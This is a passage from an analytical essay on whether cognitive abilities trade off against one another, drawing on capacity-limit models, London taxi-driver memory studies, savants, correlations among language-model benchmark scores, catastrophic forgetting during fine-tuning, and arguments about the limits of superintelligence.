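This supports a version of the fixed-budget claim in which the scarce resource is time, either to learn separate representations or to do tasks one after another. It doesn't support strict opposition, because neither task gets worse when done alone. It also goes against Hoel's principle in one respect, since having learned to read makes the button task easier to learn.

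Musslick and Cohen also describe a conflict between stability and flexibility, which looks more like Hoel's sliders. Someone who concentrates deeply on an equation will be harder to distract but slower to turn to a ringing phone, because the brain activity that supports the equation persists. Less persistence would make switching easier but distraction more likely. The brain might avoid this conflict by keeping the activity strong during the task and weakening it only when it's time to switch, but that would take extra machinery, and the brain would have to learn when to use it.

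### How the conflict changes with capacity

In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) work out when a mind with too little capacity has to do worse at one task to do better at another. Their model limits how many bits of information an agent can represent about its situation.

In a simplified version, an agent is in a corridor with a reward that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A light shows which side the reward is on. If the agent can't represent the light and goes left with probability *q*, it finds rewards on the left with probability *q* and those on the right with probability 1 − *q*. Any improvement on one side comes with an equal loss on the other, so strict opposition holds in this tiny world.

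With one bit of capacity, the agent can represent the light perfectly and always go the right way. Between these extremes, an agent that mistakes the side with probability *e* needs at least this many bits:

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

| Capacity in bits | Best success rate on both sides equally |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.19 | 75% |
| 0.53 | 90% |
| 1 | 100% |

As capacity grows, the agent gets better at both tasks, because they conflicted only when it couldn't tell them apart. At one bit the conflict is gone, and more capacity would make no difference.

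Turner and colleagues extend this to tasks with many situations and actions. They assume that the agent uses its *R* bits as well as possible to imitate ideal behaviour. *D*(*R*) is the smallest average mismatch it can achieve, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They prove that

*V*\* − *V* ≤ √*D*(*R*) / (√2 (1 − *γ*)²)

Here *V*\* is the total reward that ideal behaviour would earn on average, and *V* is what the limited agent earns. Each reward is at most 1, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because an agent that acts differently also ends up in different situations, the proof limits how far both its actions and its situations can drift from the ideal, and therefore how much reward it can lose. A standard inequality then expresses this limit in terms of *D*(*R*).

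The theorem sets a maximum for the loss, so it doesn't prove that a limited agent must do badly. Turner and colleagues note that the maximum can be useless when capacity is small. If *γ* is 0.9, for example, no agent can earn more than 10 in total, and the theorem rules nothing out unless *D*(*R*) is below 0.02. But it does guarantee zero loss when the mismatch is zero. Turner and colleagues define a task's complexity as the smallest capacity at which this happens.

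To see what agents do below that capacity, they calculated the best behaviour on a grid of nine squares. The agent started in the middle, and the reward appeared in one of two outer squares, with chances of either 50–50 or 70–30. Agents with little capacity specialised only when one reward was closer or more frequent. When the two were equally attractive, they headed for each one half the time. In the most complex arrangement, with rewards in opposite corners, their movements became almost random.

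The severity of the conflict also depended on how much the tasks had in common. When the rewards were on opposite edges, one bit was nearly enough for perfect behaviour, but performance collapsed below that. When the rewards were in neighbouring corners, perfect behaviour required more capacity, but performance suffered less at very low capacity because a move towards one corner could also be a move towards the other.

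This result is the clearest support for the fixed-budget claim, because it shows how a shortage of capacity can make two compatible tasks compete. But we can't extend the claim to every mind, since the tasks in the corridor are strictly opposed at zero bits and not at one bit. The model also leaves out learning, and the agent can't move capacity between tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how much capacity a real mind would need for everything people do. Human brains have a fixed capacity, but as Griffiths points out, designers of machines can often add more.

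### London taxi drivers

The best-known human example of a trade-off from expertise comes from London's taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets to get a licence. In 2006 Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues found that the taxi drivers knew more about London's layout than bus drivers did, but were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, then gave a much longer set of tests to 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age, schooling and IQ. These were some of the average scores:

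| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which London landmark is closer (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Recognising London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| Redrawing a complex figure after a delay (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Attempts needed to learn the places of 16 objects | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Objects placed correctly after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Recalling word pairs after a delay (scaled score) | 10.8 | 12.1 |

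The taxi drivers did significantly better on three of 22 measures of memory and significantly worse on five. They did worse mostly at forming new associations, such as between an object and its place. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 22 measures, so it is unlikely to explain all eight. There was no significant difference on the other 14, or overall on tests of attention, working memory and perception.

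Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed 79 trainee taxi drivers and 31 other men for three to four years to check whether taxi drivers' abilities were already different before training. At the start, the two groups' memory scores and brain scans didn't differ significantly. By the end, the 39 trainees who had qualified and returned for testing were better than the other men at judging distances between landmarks, but worse at recalling a complex figure.

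This is much stronger evidence of a trade-off within one person, though it isn't conclusive. The study didn't randomly assign the men to train, and only the figure test showed a significant loss. That test also used a different figure, on which the drivers in the 2009 study had not done significantly worse. Another 20 trainees failed to qualify but returned for testing. They too had become better than the other men at judging distances, and they did not do significantly worse on the figure, but the group was small enough for a moderate loss to go undetected.

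Knowing London doesn't rule out remembering a drawing, so the task itself can't be the source of the trade-off. It more plausibly comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. Its rear part grew in the trainees who qualified. Del Giudice and Crespi link the drivers' poorer learning to a smaller front part. But the volume of the front part didn't correlate with the drivers' scores on the tests they did worse on, and it hadn't shrunk in the newly qualified drivers. Woollett and Maguire suggest that storing so much information may bring the brain's circuits close to their limits. If so, the trade-off comes from the limited capacity of a particular biological system, but they admit that their results are hard to explain.

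The drivers' poorer memory for new material may not be permanent. Woollett and Maguire report that retired drivers showed the opposite pattern, which hints that this memory recovers once they stop using their knowledge of London. A working driver can't recover it by switching methods, however, because he can't temporarily set aside his knowledge of the streets.

In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), Woollett and Maguire found that taxi drivers learned their way around an unfamiliar town better than other people did. They did worse when they had to fit a new district into the London they already knew, apparently because their existing knowledge got in the way. The studies support the fixed-budget claim for certain kinds of memory, but they fall far short of showing strict opposition, since the drivers did worse on only a few tests and showed no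 detectable loss on most of the others.

### Savants

Savants seem to fit Hoel's view even better, because they combine an outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday of any date, with a serious disability. Savant skills are not very rare among autistic people. In a 1978 survey by Bernard Rimland, parents reported special abilities in about 10% of 5,400 autistic children. In 2009 Patricia Howlin and her colleagues studied 137 autistic people and found a savant skill or an exceptional score on a cognitive test in more than a quarter. The figure depends heavily on how good a skill has to be to count, and very few savants have a talent that would be astonishing even in someone without a disability.

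Howlin and her colleagues found no autistic person with a savant skill whose non-verbal IQ was below 50. This is some evidence against a trade-off, because if savants' skills weakened their other abilities, we might expect savants to be more disabled than other autistic people. But this compares different people, so it can't rule out a trade-off within each of them.

Biology could produce a trade-off between cognitive abilities. Del Giudice and Crespi mention a hypothesis that brain networks for understanding objects and those for understanding people inhibit each other, so strength in one often means weakness in the other. Musslick and Cohen cite another hypothesis, that autistic people use fewer shared representations across tasks. This would fit their advantage in finding a target among similar items and their difficulty in generalizing from separate experiences. Both hypotheses are about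 autism rather than savant skills, which most autistic people don't have.

The most striking apparent trade-off is the case of Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe described in 1977. She drew horses with extraordinary realism when she was very young and could barely speak, and her drawing declined as her language improved. This was a real trade-off if language took over something her drawing had needed. But she also started at a new school around that time, and may have lost interest in drawing. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who studied savants for decades, reported that they could usually gain language and social skills without losing their gift, and that developing the gift often helped.

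## Correlation and interference among the abilities of language models

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Researchers can copy a trained model, teach the copy something new and compare it with the original to see whether its other abilities have changed. No such comparison was possible for Nadia, so nobody can know whether she would have kept her drawing without the new school. Researchers can also compare thousands of different models on the same tests, as psychologists do with people.

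### Models that do well on one test do well on others

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was the first large study of how models' abilities correlate. Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered arithmetic, algebra, common sense, passages about history, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.5 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

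Test scores correlate more strongly in models than in people partly because models are measured better. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. But even the six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63. The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, so a low correlation in these data needn't mean that two abilities have little in common.

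The study has other weaknesses. None of the tests measured spatial ability, memory span or speed, and tests that cover a narrower range of abilities usually correlate more strongly. Many of the 591 models were also still related, because developers often make a new model by retraining or merging existing ones. If one family of models is good at everything, counting its members separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

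Ilić and Gignac also left out questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. This can't make history scores correlate with mathematics scores, since they compared each question only with its own test. But if we suspected that abilities conflict, we would look for questions that good models get wrong and bad models get right, so it would have been better to keep them.

Later studies with harder tests found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks (standard tests). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 whose 12 benchmarks include professional work and multi-step tasks at a computer's command line. The leaderboard lists some models several times, at different reasoning settings. Among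 the 96 entries with scores on every benchmark, all the correlations between benchmarks were positive and averaged 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

Creative abilities also rise together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers removed the influence of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so fluid reasoning alone doesn't explain it.

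Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors lie beneath the general one. Zhu cites two studies that used different counting rules, one finding three factors and the other eight. Zhu's own rule yielded only the general factor. Even so, several factors predicted scores on four benchmarks of economic work slightly better than a single index did, explaining 81% of the variance rather than 77%. The correlations among language models' abilities are positive however many factors there are, so the compensation claim fails for these models.

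### Old models and new ones

Spearman had to correct for age because older children were better at telling tones apart. With language models, release date causes the same problem, and it is much worse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will score lower than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on practically everything. A sample that includes both will therefore show high correlations, even between benchmarks on which current models rank differently.

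Krakauer tried to remove this effect. He compiled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. The correlations he could calculate, between eight benchmarks, averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, he then subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. All ten correlations between these five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

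The 0.82 and the 0.71 come from different sets of benchmarks, so comparing them understates the effect of release date. If the first component explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, their average correlation is about (5 × 0.90 − 1)/4, or 0.88. Removing release date therefore lowered the average from about 0.88 to 0.71, which is still well above the human figure.

Zhu made a similar correction to the 2026 leaderboard. The general factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could have been anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. The correction may also remove too much, since newer models really are better, and whatever made them better may also be what links the abilities.

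Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. These are models that work through a problem at length before answering. He split the models by release date and calculated the first component's share on four benchmarks in each period:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
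| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

We can learn almost nothing from the last figure. With only four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain around 60% of the variance on average, because the scores of so few models almost always line up in some direction by chance. The fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, on five benchmarks with seven models in each period, is better evidence. Krakauer attributes it to laboratories starting to specialise. That may be right, but seven models are still very few, and no second factor passed his test for being larger than chance. Zhu's figure of 79% in July 2026, on different and harder benchmarks, doesn't suggest that the general factor is collapsing.

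### What remains after removing the general factor

Krakauer concludes that, once we set the general factor aside, gaining one capability weakens another. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and the average was −0.24. But with five tests, subtracting each model's average gives a mean residual correlation of −1/4 whatever the tests measure, so we would expect a value near −0.24 with or without trade-offs. Only the pattern of positive and negative correlations can be informative.

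Residuals correlated at 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and at 0.53 between school arithmetic problems and short programming exercises. Correlations between the first pair of tests and the second were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate science. When Krakauer analysed the two periods separately, that negative correlation was about as strong in each, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

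Difficulty alone could produce much of this. Suppose three successive models score 30, 85 and 95 on easy benchmarks, and 5, 20 and 75 on hard ones. The second model improves mostly on the easy benchmarks, and the third, with little room left there, improves mostly on the hard ones. The gap between easy and hard scores is therefore widest for the second model, so the residuals for easy and hard benchmarks correlate negatively, even though both scores rose with each new model.

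School arithmetic and short programming exercises are the easier benchmarks in Krakauer's data, so this explanation fits his two groups. It fits less well with the residual correlation of −0.40 between general knowledge and programming. His other analysis is also hard to reconcile with strict opposition. After he controlled for release date, school arithmetic and graduate science still correlated at 0.47, so among models of the same age, those better at arithmetic tended to be better at science.

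### When models swap places

Two models can rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks even when the benchmarks are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.79, the average on Zhu's leaderboard, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders about one time in five. The leading models have similar scores, so this will happen more often among them. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, which would mean opposite orders one time in four.

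Some of these swaps follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for about half the variance in scores across a diverse set of benchmarks. A second component was barely distinguishable from chance, but it was easy to interpret. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

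This difference in profile is real, but it doesn't mean that learning to use a computer made Claude worse at mathematics. Anthropic was concentrating on agents that write code and may have put less work into mathematics. If so, the trade-off came from the laboratory's limited staff and computing, and the network may have been able to learn both.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found a more suggestive case among more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. It separated a general factor from the part of each score specific to one of six benchmarks, and estimated how size and training affected each. A tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05 units. Training to follow instructions raised the part specific to the instruction-following benchmark by 1.82 and lowered the part specific to "soft reasoning", which involves drawing conclusions from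 long stories, by 1.03.

Hardy and colleagues ask whether this is a cognitive trade-off. It might be, since the general factor also fell slightly and didn't make up for the loss in soft reasoning. But the estimate for soft reasoning was much less stable than the one for instruction following. They also compared different models, some trained to follow instructions and some not, which may have differed in other ways because of their developers' choices. To find out what the training does, we have to test the same model before and after it.

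### How a network forgets

A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes every weight in whatever direction reduces the errors on the current examples. If those examples cover only a new task, the calculation doesn't take into account errors on earlier tasks.

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the problem. Its answer on task A is *a* + *b*, which should be 2, and its answer on task B is *a*, which should be 3.

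| | *a* | *b* | Task A (should be 2) | Task B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on B alone ruins A, which is interference. But the two tasks are compatible, since the last row gets both right. The network failed at A because its training left A out. If *b* were fixed at 1, no value of *a* could satisfy both tasks, and there would be a real trade-off caused by lack of capacity. Someone who saw only the first two rows couldn't tell whether the network failed at A because of its training or because it lacked capacity.

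The same arithmetic can produce transfer. If both weights started at 0 and the right answer on B were 1, training on B would move the answer on A from 0 to 1, halfway to the right answer.

Interference happens in language models and can be severe. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models from the Qwen family to answer science questions by imitating correct answers. As the models reached high accuracy on these questions, their scores on earlier benchmarks fell substantially. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists previous studies in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by about 2% in one case and 10% in another.

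Hoel's essay lacked this kind of evidence. His principle would predict that the loss is unavoidable, but these experiments contradict that prediction.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. High rates caused catastrophic losses, but suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. So an apparent performance frontier in one experiment may only reflect the limits of one training recipe.

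Another way to prevent forgetting is to reinforce what the network has already learned while it trains on a new task. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixed general examples into the new training, as in the last row of the table, and also penalised the model for drifting away from its original answers. Together, these methods largely eliminated forgetting without making the model worse at learning the new task. The extra computing they needed is consistent with the fixed-budget claim, but the amount was small.

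The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. In reinforcement learning, a model tries its own answers and gets a reward for good ones, instead of imitating someone else's. *RL's Razor* argues that this causes less forgetting because it changes the model's behaviour less. Across the training methods it tested, models forgot more the further their answers on the new task had moved from those the original model would have given.

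A model still has some of the abilities it seems to forget. Most of the losses in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* were on tests where the model had to write out an answer, such as code or mathematics, and the losses on other tests were smaller. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites Kotha and colleagues, who conclude that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it has been given but doesn't erase the ability. A model that has just been trained on thousands of science questions might treat the next request as another science question. If so, stating the task more clearly could recover the ability.

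### Transfer from mathematics and code

Training on one subject can also help with others. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to solve mathematics problems using a tool that runs code. The model also got better at questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned when and how to use the tool, which is useful in any subject. This resembles process overlap in people, where improving one general process helps with many specialised tasks.

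Transfer between mathematical skills depends on the training method. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples, cases that show a mathematical claim to be false, first by having it imitate examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning, not the imitation, raised the model's scores on four standard mathematics benchmarks that don't require finding counterexamples.

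But training a model on one subject can make it worse at another. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which training on mathematics and logic puzzles together improved both, while training on code alone lowered mathematics scores by 3.31%. Adding code to a mixture of subjects also often lowered performance on the others. Code and mathematics therefore don't always help each other, even though both demand precise reasoning.

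*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on other subjects harmed its mathematics and science skills more than its puzzle and logic skills. The effect of one subject on another can therefore differ from the effect in the other direction, as it can in the mutualism model of human development. In that model's terms, some values of *M* are positive and others negative, and we have to measure each pair.

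The 3.31% drop in mathematics after training on code alone is modest evidence that improving one ability can lower another in the same network, but the training included no mathematics to help the model retain what it had learned. A fairer test of the fixed-budget claim would give every model the same total amount of training and well-chosen settings, while varying the proportions of code and mathematics.

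### Does interference shrink as models grow?

Bigger models may forget less because they have more room to keep skills apart. When Turner and colleagues gave their agent in the corridor enough capacity, its two tasks stopped conflicting. Early work by Ramasesh and colleagues also suggested that larger networks forget less.

Recent fine-tuning experiments mostly don't show that larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* tested models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and found the same trade-off between learning to answer science questions and keeping earlier abilities at all three sizes. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, except that smaller models lost more of a few abilities, most clearly citing sources. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that larger models forgot more, though it suggests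 that they may still forget less when the new training uses a very large and general dataset.

The two-weight network helps to explain why size isn't enough. Adding a hundred more weights wouldn't protect task A if training on task B still changed *a* without accounting for the effect on task A. Extra weights make it possible to keep both skills, but training has to use them. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reaches a similar conclusion from a 14-billion-weight model, which still forgot catastrophically with bad settings but kept its abilities with good ones.

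These results suggest that interference will not go away by itself. They are also evidence against the idea that it comes from a lack of capacity, since a bigger network should then have less of it. A larger model that loses as much as a smaller one may still end up better, because it started with better general abilities. The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading ones, so the relationship could change at larger sizes.

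### Why models' scores rise together

Differences in size are one obvious reason for the correlations. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of weights correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, which leaves most of the variance in that score unexplained. Most of the improvement came before about 10 billion weights. Zhu cites an analysis of Hugging Face's leaderboard in which removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Even then, models' abilities correlate about as strongly as people's do.

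Training data is another likely cause. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of text from the internet. If every model had the same text, this couldn't explain why some are better than others, but a developer who collects more text, or filters it better, will usually get more history, chemistry and code at once. This works like Thomson's overlapping samples, with documents in place of mental processes, so abilities can rise together without one helping another.

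Laboratories also choose which abilities to improve. Human development has no close parallel to this, except perhaps a school that teaches every subject. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

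Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks that the laboratories' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. The transfer from mathematics to philosophy questions is evidence against it, at least for skills such as using a tool. The actual world is probably a mixture, in which some training improves abilities outside its subject, but a laboratory that wants a model to be good at advanced mathematics still has to train it for that.

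We can't tell from strong correlations between models whether a single model faces trade-offs. Unequal budgets can hide a trade-off, as in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, and laboratories' budgets are very unequal. In the example where people specialised enough to make the correlation −0.40, increasing the standard deviation of the budgets from 20 to 100 raises it to 0.69, close to what Ilić and Gignac found.

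Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no laboratory has trained for, and checking whether it still correlates with the other benchmarks. A high correlation would be good evidence for the deep world. But it is hard to tell what is unusual for a model, because people outside the laboratories don't know what it was trained on.

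## What dependence between faculties means for very general intelligence

High correlations between abilities, in people or in language models, don't settle whether a mind could far exceed ours. The case that one could rests on a short argument, most of which Kaura makes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*:

1. Cognitive abilities share resources and processes.
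2. More resources or better methods can therefore improve many abilities at once, which moves the performance frontier outward.
3. Nothing we know places humans on that frontier.
4. So a mind could exceed us at most of the tasks that matter, without being the best at every task.

The argument allows for trade-offs, because a machine with more resources than a human, like the earlier generalist, can face a strict trade-off between two abilities and still beat a person at both.

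### From people to other designs

The correlations among people support the first step less than they seem to. Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson could beat Alexander's grandmother at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling. It's less clear whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different things. "Strength" is still a useful word because these abilities usually go together. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math SAT scores, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands.

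This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But some of the reasons Alexander gives for the correlations apply only to people, such as better schooling, better nutrition and less exposure to lead, which each raise many abilities at once.

Alexander's comparisons between species and between language models are more relevant. Humans do better than chimps, cows or fish at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 at both. He attributes this to brains and artificial networks both being large, flexible learners. A bigger network with more training data gets better at a wide range of tasks.

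Abilities don't improve together in every design. A chess computer with more processors gets better only at chess, and Alexander accepts that evolution gave birds a specialised instinct for navigation. But one kind of design whose abilities do improve together is enough to show that a very general intelligence is possible. Large networks trained on varied data seem to be one, although laboratories also work on many abilities separately.

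Even then, the abilities may be very uneven at the extremes. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is in the top 1%. If chess skill is normally distributed and he was the best of a hundred million players, he was about 5.6 standard deviations above average at chess but only 2.3 above average in IQ. We would expect that gap if the correlation between chess skill and IQ were about 0.4. This is only one example, but a machine that developers build to be extraordinary at one task may likewise be much less extraordinary at others.

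### More resources and better methods

For the second step, a mind needs extra capacity and has to learn to use it. The agent in the corridor could do both of its tasks once it had enough capacity to tell them apart, but larger language models often forget as much as smaller ones when their training is poorly designed.

Some limits apply however many resources a mind has, but a mind can be subject to the same limit as us and still be far better at the task. A reader commenting on Kaura's post pointed out that sorting a list takes a proven minimum number of operations. Putting a million shuffled cards in order by comparing two at a time takes at least 18.5 million comparisons on average. A person making one comparison a second, day and night, would need seven months, while a computer can finish in seconds.

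The same reader noted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed amount of noisy data. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, its true chance of heads could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and thinking harder about those flips won't narrow the range. Kelly makes a similar objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because that takes experiments.

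He is right that a superintelligence would need experiments, and this is a good reason to doubt that it would cure every disease in a week. But human scientists need experiments too, so a mind that chose better ones, or learned more from each result, would still outperform them.

### How close people are to the limits

Some tasks are too hard for any mind to do well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as we like, bound only by the laws of physics. It still couldn't make reliable long-range predictions about a chaotic system, because small uncertainties in such a system grow exponentially.

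Weather is the classic example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown 32-fold, after ten days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely would add only two days, and a thousand times as precisely about twenty. At some point quantum uncertainty prevents any further improvement.

A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how much rain usually falls in April, or notice patterns that we have missed. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But a superintelligence could still manipulate people, since con artists do so without precise predictions.

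These ceilings reduce the number of tasks at which anything could far exceed humans, but they don't make abilities oppose one another. They also don't apply to every task, and Heninger and Johnson have no doubt that many tasks leave ample room for performance above the human level.

Forecasting world events shows that most people can perform well below what is achievable without knowing it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a tournament whose best participants, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away.

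In the first year, the superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is as good as guessing. That is equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65% rather than 57%. But superforecasters are people, so their success can't show that the best people have room to improve.

Chess is better evidence for that, since programs now play far better than any world champion. We have no comparable measurement for abilities such as telling a funny story. The third step of the argument is therefore well supported for some abilities, but for others it relies on the lack of any evidence that people are at the limit. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about superintelligence, accepts that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. It argues, rightly it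 seems, that this is no reason to expect AI to stall close to the human level.

### One weak faculty can hold back the rest

If faculties depend on one another, improving one can help the others, but a weakness in one can also undermine the others. Suppose a task needs five faculties, each succeeding nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one of them succeeds only three times in ten, the chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or 20%.

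| Success rates of the five faculties | Success rate on the task |
|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 59% |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 20% |
| Four at 1, one at 0.3 | 30% |
| All five at 0.99 | 95% |

Perfecting the four strong faculties would increase the success rate from 20% to only 30%, whereas raising the weak one to 0.9 would increase it to nearly 60%. A mind with several superhuman faculties can therefore do worse than an ordinary person at a task that also requires its weak faculty.

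The calculation assumes that the mind gets one attempt and can't work around its weakness. If the mind can tell when its weak faculty has failed, and can use that faculty in up to three independent attempts, the faculty's success rate rises from 30% to 66%, and success on the whole task rises from 20% to 43%.

People have weak faculties too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list our very limited working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, and inability to do two demanding tasks at once. If one of these holds back much of our thinking, then a mind like ours without that weakness could be much better at many tasks. This somewhat supports the idea that humans are well inside the frontier.

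Dependence could also make progress look sudden. If four faculties are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0, the system fails every time. Raising the fifth to 0.9 makes it succeed 59% of the time. Another reader of Kaura's post expected AI to improve gradually if minds consist of many specialised parts, because developers would improve the parts separately. The other four faculties may have improved gradually for years, but someone who tested only the complete task would see no progress until the fifth improved.

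### The uneven profile of GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how uneven two language models' abilities were. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with at least the range of cognitive abilities that a well-educated adult has, and at least as much skill in them. Its test gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, which come from a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's work.

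| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and none got worse, so there is no sign of strict opposition among them. This comparison doesn't test the fixed-budget claim, because the two models didn't have the same resources.

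The zero for storing memories matters more than its ten points suggest. A system that can't store memories forgets yesterday's shopping list and has to relearn a project's background in every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a severe impairment from this amnesia.

Their total doesn't reflect this dependence, because it just adds up the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets excellence in one ability hide the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent.

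Multiplying all ten scores would be no better, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero even though GPT-5 can do much more. Few tasks need all ten abilities. Proofreading a letter doesn't require hearing or remembering last week, while managing a client's accounts for a year requires a good memory. To predict how well a system will do at a task, we need to know which faculties the task uses and whether anything can substitute for them.

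This is also why an uneven profile doesn't rule out a very general intelligence. Such an intelligence has to do well at most tasks that matter, and it might manage that with one poor faculty if it had a good substitute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI, but under a definition that requires parity with an educated adult across the whole profile.

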